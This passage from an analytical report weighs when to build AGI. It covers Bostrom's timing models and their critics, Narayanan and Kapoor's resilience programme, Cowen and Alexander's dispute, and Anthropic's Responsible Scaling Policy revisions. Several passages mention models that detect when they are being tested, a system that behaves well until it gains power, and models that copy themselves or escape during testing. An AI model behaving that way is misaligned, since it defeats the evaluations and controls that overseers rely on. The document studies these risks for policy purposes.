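Bostrom then dropped the assumption that safety research progresses steadily. He expects it to advance fastest just after a system capable of AGI exists, when researchers can study the system and use it to help them. In most versions of this model, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years at that point. In many of them, it is also best to speed up development to reach that point sooner.

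In a further version, the planner doesn't know the starting risk and tests the system as safety work proceeds. A system with a 20% risk fails each test 20% of the time. The best launch date depends on the test results, so the planner needs a rule for launching early if the system keeps passing and working longer if it keeps failing. Even these tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Real tests could be less informative, because some models can now detect when people are testing them.

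### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objected that Bostrom ignored future generations and consent, which a surgeon gets from the patient before operating. Häggström thinks anyone taking such a gamble should first have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects most people to refuse a 1,000-year life if it came with even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse.

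Readers raised related objections under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit argued that the calculation omits much of what people now alive want, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Another commenter said the premise had settled the answer in advance, because people now alive should obviously gamble on AI if only their survival matters and only AI can make them live for centuries. By the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality.

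Bostrom answered that he was working out the consequences of one moral view, which he doesn't fully hold but which might be part of a better one. He added that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. The commenter replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive went on to live happily.

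That example is a serious problem for Bostrom's calculation, because universal infertility wouldn't shorten the life of anyone now alive. He can still say, as he does, that the paper doesn't support any policy by itself. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving development into secret military projects or becoming permanent. His results are most useful for showing how much someone must care about future generations, or about consent, to justify a long delay.

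### What a year's delay must achieve

A simpler calculation, using invented risks, illustrates the trade-off. It includes only people now alive and rests on the assumption that success would end ordinary mortality. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, which fits Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day.

If building AGI today carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, the expected share of people who survive is 90%. If we wait a year, 0.75% of people die in the meantime. If the risk has fallen to q by then, the expected share of survivors is 99.25% × (1 − q), which is greater than 90% only if q is below about 9.3%. The risk must therefore fall by about 0.7 percentage points, or one-fifteenth, during the year. If the risk started at 1%, it would have to fall by three-quarters. If it started below 0.75%, no amount of progress would justify the wait.

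Bostrom's models use a death rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times the real rate of 0.75%, because a constant rate of 2.5% gives a life expectancy of 40 years. At 2.5%, the risk in this example would have to fall below 7.7% within the year. Real people die at low rates when young and high rates when old, so Bostrom overstates how many would die during a short wait. In his case of a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, putting 0.75% into his formula lengthens the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years. The true answer would be somewhat shorter, since people now alive will die at higher rates as they age, but probably still years. This weakens his conclusion that delays should usually be modest.

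### Adding future generations

Now suppose that future generations matter too, that extinction would prevent them from existing, and that a delay would not harm them. Let W be the value of their lives divided by the value of saving everyone now alive. Building now is worth 0.9 × (1 + W), and waiting a year is worth (1 − q) × (0.9925 + W). The table shows how far the 10% risk must fall for waiting a year to be worth as much as building now.

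| Weight of future generations (W) | Necessary fall in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 |

At a weight of 1,000, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by seven in a million. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* describes this argument for delay and then disputes it. The argument is that delay shortens the lives of people now alive, but this harm is negligible compared with the loss of all future generations.

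Waiting can also endanger future generations. Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of dying out from another cause, such as an engineered pandemic, and that AGI would remove this danger. Then waiting is worthwhile only if the AI risk falls by at least 0.09 percentage points a year, however large W is. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also weighed AI risk against other dangers, and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. Giving future generations a very large weight therefore supports waiting while safety research is making good progress, but not forever.

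### Inputs that nobody has measured

Both Jones and Bostrom had to invent their most important inputs. Estimates of the catastrophe probability, such as those from the forecasting tournament, are personal judgements. In Jones's simplest model with γ at 1, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% cuts the optimal period of AI use from 40 years to zero. A government relying on such a model could get whatever answer it wanted by adjusting a number nobody can check.

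The models are more trustworthy as guides to which inputs matter. In Jones's table, with γ at 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the threshold by about two percentage points, while doubling lifespans raises it by 24 points. Someone deciding whether AGI is worth the risk should therefore spend more time studying whether it will lengthen lives than how rich it will make people.

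Jones's thresholds also show when the disagreement in the tournament matters. If AI lengthens lives as much as he supposes, both the superforecasters, who put the risk from AGI at 1%, and the AI experts, who put it at 6%, would build it. If AI only raises growth to 10% and γ is 2, the threshold is 4.9%, so only the superforecasters would build it. Some analysts would prefer decision rules that don't need probabilities, but those rules still require a view about which outcomes are possible and how bad they are.

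### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Häggström quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point has an expected value at least a hundred times that of a million human lives. A millionth of a percentage point is one in 100 million, and a hundred times a million lives is 100 million lives, so the claim requires a future with at least 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) people. With stakes that large, even a tiny reduction in the risk can outweigh any harm to people now alive. Häggström wrote in a 2016 book that he would feel extremely uneasy if politicians took Bostrom's argument literally.

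They would also find it hard to apply. A developer could say that AGI has a one in 100 million chance of saving those 10 quadrillion people from some other disaster, and that stopping it would therefore be monstrous. B and L are then both enormous, and the threshold depends on their ratio. Nobody knows either number, so the argument favors whichever side assumes the larger future.

Bounded well-being prevents some of this. In Jones's model with γ at 2, even infinite wealth can't make a life worth more than 7 on his scale. But this cap applies to each person, so a planner who adds up well-being across an unlimited number of people can still reach any total. A planner could cap the total too, but would then have to accept that beyond some point, saving more people hardly matters.

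Another response is to ignore very small probabilities. But if a planner ignores every risk below one in a million, a developer could take 10,000 steps that each add slightly less risk than that, and together they would add almost 1%. To count that risk, the planner would have to judge the steps as a group, and someone would have to decide which steps belong together.

The problem is less severe than it looks for the decision whether to build AGI at all, because a 1% or 6% risk isn't tiny. People take a 1% risk of death in surgery seriously even though quadrillions of future lives aren't at stake. The problem is bigger for smaller decisions, such as whether one company should delay one model by a month, which may change the risk of extinction only minutely.

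### Cluelessness about the long run

Even ordinary choices have unpredictable effects. Walking down one street instead of another may change who meets whom, and so which people are born centuries later. But we have no reason to expect either street to lead to better results, so we can treat those effects as cancelling out. The philosopher Hilary Greaves contrasted such cases with "complex cluelessness", in which we have particular reasons to expect large effects, both good and bad, and no good way to weigh them.

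A delay to AGI looks like a case of complex cluelessness. It gives safety researchers more time, but it could also let a less careful developer take the lead. Chips could also accumulate while companies wait, making progress more sudden when they resume. Suppose our best assessment is that a year's delay could do anything from reducing risk by three percentage points to increasing it by one. The earlier example requires a reduction of 0.7 points, which falls inside that range, so the calculation gives no answer unless someone picks a number from the range.

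Anthony DiGiovanni took the problem further in 2025 by considering unawareness. Planners can't list all the important consequences of their choices, since some depend on technologies and ideas that nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni argues that planners have no good reason to assume the missing consequences cancel out. If he is right, they often can't say which option is better overall, even as a rough guess.

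One response is to leave the distant future out of the calculation. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* compares the case for delay to a proposal for a catastrophic war that would pay off over the next billion years. Almost everyone would reject it, because nobody can predict consequences that far ahead. Leaving out the distant future in the delay example would return the threshold to 9.3%.

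Most long-run forecasts fail, but a commenter on Bostrom's paper thought extinction was an exception, because we can be confident that a country whose people have all died will still have no people in a thousand years. This is true, and it justifies caring about extinction's effects beyond the present generation. But we can't infer from it whether a particular delay would make extinction more or less likely. Planners have to work that out from nearer events, such as how rivals would react and whether safety research would make progress. Planners may be badly informed about these events, but they can learn about them within a few years.

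### A developer's own calculation

All these calculations assume that someone decides on behalf of everyone affected. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* makes this assumption too, but calls it "a big if". In practice, companies decide for themselves and may reach a different answer from the same probabilities.

If success is worth 100 to the world and extinction is a loss of 1,000, society's threshold is 9%. A company's owners who would receive 1% of the gain and suffer 0.1% of the loss have a B of 1 and an L of 1, so their threshold is 50%. Even owners who care only about staying alive may want to go faster than everyone else. Binder found that selfish actors should be willing to take riskier gambles than humanity as a whole, and warned that spreading safety techniques might therefore not reduce existential risk.

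Competition can lead even a public-spirited company to build. Suppose its own system would carry a 10% risk, and it expects a rival to launch one with a 12% risk if it holds back. Building then reduces the risk from 12% to 10%. If the rival reasons the same way, believing its own system is the safer one, the world ends up taking a risk that neither company would have chosen if both could have stopped.

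*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a model with a leader and a follower to estimate how much coordination could lower the chance of a global catastrophe. That chance is 80% if they race, 29% if the leader alone pauses at the best moment and works on safety, and 6.7% if both pause for 24 months. These figures assume that AI would take 18 months at full speed to get through its most dangerous period of growth. If it would take 36 months, they rise to 87%, 49% and 26%. The percentages therefore depend heavily on this assumption, but the ranking of the options stays the same.

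A company can also be more cautious than is good for society. It receives only a small part of the benefit from a cure that saves millions of strangers, but a scandal could ruin the company. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses can therefore take too little risk or too much, though too much seems more likely when developers are racing for a large prize.

### Amodei's dice

The break-even rule treats p as something the decision-maker can estimate but not change. Amodei rejects this view, along with the image of cosmic dice, because he thinks developers can make p very small by building AI carefully.

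This is a good objection to the rule, but it leads to a longer calculation of the same kind. Let x be a set of precautions, p(x) the risk that remains and C(x) what the precautions cost. The expected value of building is now

(1 − p(x))B − p(x)L − C(x).

An extra precaution is worthwhile if the reduction in risk multiplied by B + L exceeds the precaution's cost. The developer should choose the best set of precautions and then build only if the expected value is positive. The table gives an invented example, again with B at 100 and L at 1,000.

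| Plan | Risk | Cost of precautions | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 20% | 0 | −120 |
| Careful | 5% | 10 | 35 |
| Very careful | 4% | 25 | 31 |

Someone who knew only about the rushed plan would refuse to build AGI, but would choose the careful plan if they knew about all three. This supports Amodei. But if the best available precautions left a 15% risk, the expected value would be −65 even if those precautions had no downsides, and the right choice would be not to build. Amodei accepts this in principle but doesn't say what level of risk would make Anthropic stop.

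In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled a version of this choice in which a company divides its computing power between customers, capabilities research and safety research. A regulator wants to limit the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying any advance by more than a year, since a rival might catch up after that.

In this model, slowing down helps only if the company uses the extra time to learn how to make its systems safer. Some of the danger comes from each step to a more capable system, and going more slowly doesn't make the step smaller. The rest comes from each month in which a dangerous system is running, and a delay adds months.

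Gan's company therefore starts with safety research and develops its more capable systems later. Its computing power quadruples in a year, so if it waits a year, it can run its original programme on an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for safety. In one version of this plan, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years, including all the value from the first two years. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, and the other figures depend on similar judgements.

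The plan works only if safety research is productive enough. In Gan's example, the final system would start out 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so the company must halve the danger almost six times. If it puts all its computers on safety research, it needs about three months for each halving, or a little over 17 months in total. The regulator can allow 30 months, which is the 18 months of development at full speed plus the extra year. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumed, the company couldn't finish in time, and the regulator would have to accept either more danger or a longer delay. Amodei thinks safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones. Gan finds this encouraging, but points out that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes.

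## AI as Normal Technology and the case for resilience over prediction

Gan, Jones and Bostrom all needed figures that nobody has measured. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already argued, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments should not act on such figures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in 2025, eleven days after *AI 2027*, they advised governments to do without them by preparing for many kinds of shocks instead of trying to predict one.

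"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean that AI will transform economies over decades, that people can stay in control of it throughout, and that mostly familiar methods can handle its dangers. It counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't imply a minor effect. The paper calls this future the median outcome but gives no probabilities.

### From invention to everyday use

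Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four parts. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often along with changes to workplaces, customs and laws. Invention can advance quickly while the other three lag. Benchmark scores mostly measure invention, so they are a poor guide to AI's economic effects. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, but that doesn't show it can do a lawyer's job.

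One reason for the lag is that mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still used decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods can fail in ways that testing misses. A tool from the medical software company Epic seemed good at predicting sepsis in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

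Danger also limits how fast developers can learn. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through practice too, but this took more than two decades because developers had to test them on real roads, where mistakes are dangerous.

Organisations change slowly too. Factories saw little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved its use.

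This is good evidence that useful applications arrive later than impressive demonstrations. It is weaker evidence that the delay will last decades, because AI reaches people through computers they already own and may also speed up building applications. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people still need time to change their habits, even when software is free and instantly available.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made two predictions that could count against their view if proved wrong: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is open to interpretation. For instance, they discount an experiment in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly.

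### The case against restricting who builds AI

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can get powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build models and bans on publishing model weights. They think such policies would be hard to enforce, because many organisations know how to build capable models and the cost of doing so keeps falling. They also think the policies would make failures worse, because if everyone relies on a few models, a flaw in one exposes everyone, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

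Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a model's developer is well placed to spot misuse. A criminal and a marketing department may both ask a model for a persuasive email, and nothing in the request shows which one is asking. Email filters, web browsers and trained staff have a better chance of catching a fraudulent email, so they would put most of the defences there.

"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that the two views of AI favor conflicting policies. If superintelligence is coming, a handful of developers is easier to watch than thousands, but if AI is a normal technology, concentrating it in a few hands is one of the main dangers. The paper argues that a compromise would probably not work. It instead seeks policies that people with very different values can accept, and that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. The table lists the main measures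 it proposes.

| Aim | Measures |
|---|---|
| Protect the foundations of democracy | Support a free press and fair labour markets |
| Build the capacity to respond | Fund research on AI risks, require transparency from developers, hire technical experts into government, cooperate internationally, teach the public about AI |
| Prepare for specific harms | Set up early-warning systems, require reports of harmful incidents, protect whistleblowers and researchers, encourage defenders to use AI |
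| Spread power more widely | Promote competition and open models, make AI available for defence, have several regulators instead of one |

They expect the measures in the first three rows to help no matter what happens. The measures in the last row could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend pursuing those cautiously and being ready to change course.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, gives more detail. For cybersecurity, it recommends that experts use AI to look for weaknesses in the systems of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and that rewards for reporting flaws extend beyond technology companies' products. For biological threats, it recommends better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts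 to try to make dangerous compounds so that gaps are found before attackers can use them. These measures would also work against attackers who don't use AI.

The essay replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI dangerous enough to justify stopping companies from releasing some products. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that nuclear nonproliferation has been enormously costly, and has worked as well as it has only because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck. They also noted that the American government once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

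### Cowen's plunge and Alexander's starship

Tyler Cowen distrusts forecasts even more. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, Cowen (2023) points out that nobody foresaw the long-run effects of fire, printing or fossil fuels. He thinks we should respond to predictions of extinction with "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He also warns that arguing about the distant future makes people gloomy, because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a complicated society will hold together.

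Cowen acknowledges that few people would board a plane if they had no idea whether it could land. But he argues that upheaval is unavoidable, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, and that the choice is whether to get something in return for it. He thinks AI could bring immense benefits, help with other existential risks and prolong America's lead, and he sees no realistic prospect of international cooperation. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", though he supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

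Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude from "we have no idea what will happen" that "it will be fine". He argues that if astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would relax just because they didn't know what it was going to do.

Alexander then looked for a better version of Cowen's argument. One version is that none of the about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of farming has killed humanity, so the usual risk is close to zero. Alexander countered that on about a dozen occasions a more intelligent species succeeded its ancestor and wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100%. His account of human evolution is too tidy, but it shows that the estimated risk depends heavily on the comparison chosen. Another version is that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes,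 but listing more things the aliens might want doesn't make the starship safer. He also rejected the idea that a danger can be ignored until someone proves it. He recalled that early in the Covid pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander is right that ignorance isn't evidence of safety. He mostly passes over Cowen's actual reason for going ahead with AI, which is that the alternative is also risky. But that reason depends on several forecasts, including that rivals won't cooperate and that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. Someone who is radically agnostic about the future isn't entitled to those forecasts either.

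Alexander's advice to give a statement a 50% probability when you know nothing about it doesn't work well here, because "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes very little" can't all have a 50% chance of being true. His 33% estimate for extinction came from thinking about the question at length, so it is a personal judgement like those in the forecasting tournament.

A reader's comment under *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* separates long-run effects from immediate failures. An engineer can see that a reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society. Cowen's examples show that people are bad at predicting changes to society, which doesn't mean that nobody can find a dangerous fault in a particular AI system.

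### Scattered knowledge and the control dilemma

Cowen hoped that people's "inner Hayekian" would pull them away from worrying about doom. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner can gather the knowledge an economy depends on, because it is scattered among millions of people and much of it concerns local and temporary circumstances. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, and hardly any of them need to know why it became scarce.

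Narayanan and Kapoor make the related point that organisations leave much of what they know unwritten, so each industry has to find out for itself how to use AI well. They also think control should usually rest with the people closest to a system's use, not with governments or model developers, but for a different reason. They argue that central control leaves society exposed to a single point of failure.

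The fact that knowledge is scattered is a strong argument against detailed rules for how every hospital uses AI, but a much weaker one against a limit on one dangerous activity. Governments took lead out of petrol, for example, without knowing what every driver needed. Some of the most important knowledge about advanced AI is also concentrated in a few companies, which can study a model for months before anyone else sees it. Prices don't solve this problem, because a customer who buys access to a model doesn't pay for the risk it creates for strangers.

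In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described another problem for planners, now called the control dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, in the early decades of the car, people didn't think manufacturers were responsible for safety, and by the time that view changed, whole cities depended on cars.

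Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise how little people know early on. They say it would have been useful at the start of the Industrial Revolution to think about what an industrial world would look like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. In a review on Jotwell, a legal scholar takes them to mean that AGI safety laws written now would regulate the wrong things. But a government that waits until it knows what to regulate may no longer be able to do so effectively.

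Collingridge recommended keeping decisions easy to reverse, and much of the resilience programme fits this advice. For example, a hospital that can work without its computers for a week is better prepared for many kinds of attack, and it can drop the arrangement if it proves unnecessary. Promoting open models fits the advice badly, because nobody can recall a model once it is published.

### Three ways to choose without agreeing on the odds

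People who don't trust probabilities can use decision rules that don't require them. The scores below are invented and cover three possible worlds. In the mild world, AI is fairly harmless. In the fixable world, it causes serious damage that a prepared society can repair. In the deadly world, advanced AI is likely to escape control and kill people on a vast scale.

| Option | Mild | Fixable | Deadly | Expected value | Largest regret |
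|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as now | 100 | 20 | −100 | 78 | 90 |
| Continue and build resilience | 80 | 60 | −80 | 69 | 70 |
| Halt | 0 | 10 | −10 | 1 | 100 |

If the mild world has a probability of 80%, the fixable world 15% and the deadly world 5%, continuing as now has an expected value of 0.80 × 100 + 0.15 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 = 78, the highest of the three options.

Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, without using probabilities. An option's regret in a given world is the gap between its score and the best score any option gets there. In the deadly world the best score is −10, from halting, so continuing as now has a regret of 90 and resilience has a regret of 70. In the mild world, halting has a regret of 100. Resilience therefore has the smallest maximum regret.

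A more cautious planner might compare only the worst scores, which are −100, −80 and −10, and choose to halt.

Leaving out the probabilities doesn't settle the argument, because the planner still has to choose a rule and defend the scores. If the planner thinks catastrophe is much worse than the table implies, and changes the deadly scores to −1,000 for continuing as now and −800 for resilience, minimax regret now favours halting. Expected value ties the other two options at 33 each.

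The planner must also choose which worlds to include. Suppose someone adds a world in which a halt lets a hostile state build AGI in secret, and scores halting there at −150 but both other options above −80. The worst-case rule then favours resilience. The rule also favours the same option whether the chance of the deadly world is 5% or one in a billion, which few people would accept in ordinary life.

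If the chance of the deadly world stays at 5%, resilience has a higher expected value than continuing as now once the chance of the fixable world exceeds 30%. People who disagree about whether that second chance is 10% or 20% can still agree on what to do, because both figures are below 30%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that help under many assumptions is reasonable, but it too involves a choice of values. In the table, resilience loses 20 points in the mild world, so choosing it requires judging that the protection is worth the loss. They also believe a state shouldn't limit people's freedom for reasons that reasonable people can reject. Someone who agrees will give a compulsory halt a lower score even if it saves lives.

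### The economy and cyberattacks in 2026

The economic evidence so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. By May 2026, according to their summary of Thompson's article, American economic growth was still about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable to AI. But many people who expect AGI soon would have expected the same by this point. Kapoor (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, writes that the two camps agree substantially about the near term, including that AI will behave much like a normal tool until strong AGI arrives. The state of the economy in 2026 therefore does little to show which camp is right about what happens afterwards.

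Some evidence points to faster adoption. The leading AI companies' combined revenue in 2025 was about twice what forecasters had expected. But customers' willingness to pay doesn't show that they get more done, since the programmers in METR's trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this concerns invention, which Narayanan and Kapoor say can speed up without suddenly affecting the economy.

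Cyberattacks are a harder test, because criminals can use a new model without redesigning a factory or retraining its staff. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking abilities. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges. Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* reports that Mythos was also the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated break-in, which would take a human team an estimated 20 hours. It did not complete a simulation involving the systems that run industrial equipment.

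Blank (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Mythos* that Mythos shifts the advantage towards attackers, but defenders have also gained from it. The *'Claude Mythos AI' directory* lists a report on using Mythos to strengthen the Firefox browser, and the report's title refers to more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined. Which side benefits more may depend on the target. Firefox has specialists who can fix a flaw and send the repair to users, but a small hospital may have nobody to install it.

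In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders. They still had a good argument for this in 2026, since such tools had found flaws on a superhuman scale for years and, although anyone could download them, had mostly strengthened defences. But Narayanan and Kapoor now accepted that AI might upset the balance again and that the transition would not be smooth by default. They recalled that in the internet's early days, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites before defenders caught up.

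They also accepted that restricting access to the most advanced models might help briefly, and that testing models before release could give defenders a head start. They think the priority should be to use that time well, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. This is sensible, but it makes resilience depend partly on prediction. A company has to recognise that a model is dangerous before releasing it, and a government has to know how long repairs will take. If a hospital needs two years to replace its vulnerable systems and criminals get an equivalent model in six months, then even under a sound plan the hospital is exposed for 18 months.

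Kapoor and Narayanan have also been open to evidence about AI agents. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Writing with colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google hadn't released the code. They still counted the project as part of the mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. They asked for independent evaluations because their view depends on how well agents perform outside Google's own demonstrations.

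Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that governments had done little to build resilience. The American federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. Resilience requires legislators, agencies and thousands of organisations to act, while a president can restrict a few companies with a single order. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather improve ordinary policymaking than rely on such orders. If governments can't improve it, resilience will be as hard to carry out as the restrictions the two reject.

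### Harms that leave nobody to recover

The most serious objection to resilience is that it works only if society survives the harm. Backup systems and trained staff can shorten a power cut, but they can't undo extinction, which is why resilience still scores −80 in the deadly world.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI systems won't get enough power to do such harm unless people give it to them. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner will shut it down long before anyone lets a similar system run a factory. Any system that wins people's trust will still face monitoring, automatic cut-offs, limits on its access, and the defences society has built against human attackers.

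"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that we don't yet know whether the true risk is zero and that research could tell us. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But measuring an asteroid doesn't make an impact more likely, whereas researchers may be unable to learn how a much more capable AI system behaves without building it.

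The paperclip example is a good answer to the fear of a system that takes its orders too literally, but it does little to address Yudkowsky's worry in 2013, which was a system that behaves well until it has the power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's inner workings and use other AI systems to help catch it. These methods may not keep up with more capable models, since some models can already detect when they are being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that the danger comes mainly from systems in use, but a system that escaped during testing wouldn't need to earn anyone's trust first.

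The programme could fail even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the median outcome, because extinction would be far from the median. In case they are wrong, they ask governments to be ready to change course and suggest watching how quickly people adopt new AI applications. But they don't say how fast adoption would have to be before a government should act, or what it should do then.

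## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan made of conditional commitments

Anthropic has tried to specify in advance what should make it change course. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), was the first of the safety frameworks that twelve companies now have. Under the policy's conditional commitments, if a model could do a particular dangerous thing, Anthropic would have particular safeguards ready before going further.

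### How the 2023 version worked

Anthropic borrowed the policy's structure from the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, matched a set of abilities with a set of precautions. ASL-1 covered plainly harmless systems, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, including Claude 2. These models might offer information about biological weapons, but too unreliably to be of much use.

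A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined those early signs as succeeding at half of a list of test tasks. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

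A model can be dangerous before anyone releases it, because a thief could steal its weights or it could escape during internal use. Anthropic therefore set one standard for training and storing a model and another for deploying it. It pledged to pause training or delay the release if it couldn't meet the standard for a given level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this pledge perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Anthropic also stated in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models wouldn't make such a risk from its own models acceptable.

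The policy did not require a forecast of when dangerous abilities would appear. Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and at least every three months. If progress sped up, the tests would come sooner. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to write the tests for it before training an ASL-3 model. It correctly guessed that the ASL-3 requirements might start to matter within a year or two (it put them into effect 20 months later), but the policy would have worked as well if the guess had been wrong.

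The policy did need a different forecast, of whether a model that passed one test would still be safe at the next, when it might have almost four times the effective compute. The policy called for a sixfold margin, meaning that the tests should detect the danger while a model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) recorded on its page of policy updates that its methods couldn't make such predictions confidently, and it dropped the figure. It also admitted that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, but it judged the resulting risk to be minimal.

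### What version 3.0 replaced

The policy has now gone through nine versions, five of them since February 2026. The table lists the main changes.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels and the pledge to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Anthropic must argue that a model is far from each threshold; fixed tests go |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Higher weapons threshold added; promise to define the next level's tests in advance dropped |
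| 2.2 | May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Pledge to pause dropped; safety roadmap and risk reports added |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic's freedom to pause stated more clearly |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Trustees can demand an outside review |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons rewritten |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Threshold for automated AI research rewritten |

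Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (2026) dropped the pledge to pause and separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic committed to keeping its existing ASL-3 protections in any case, but listed security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves among its recommendations for the industry.

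Anthropic replaced it with two documents. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company grades itself against but doesn't treat as hard commitments. In the Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The reports cover the models it sells and some that it uses only internally.

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own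 safeguards are as good as theirs.

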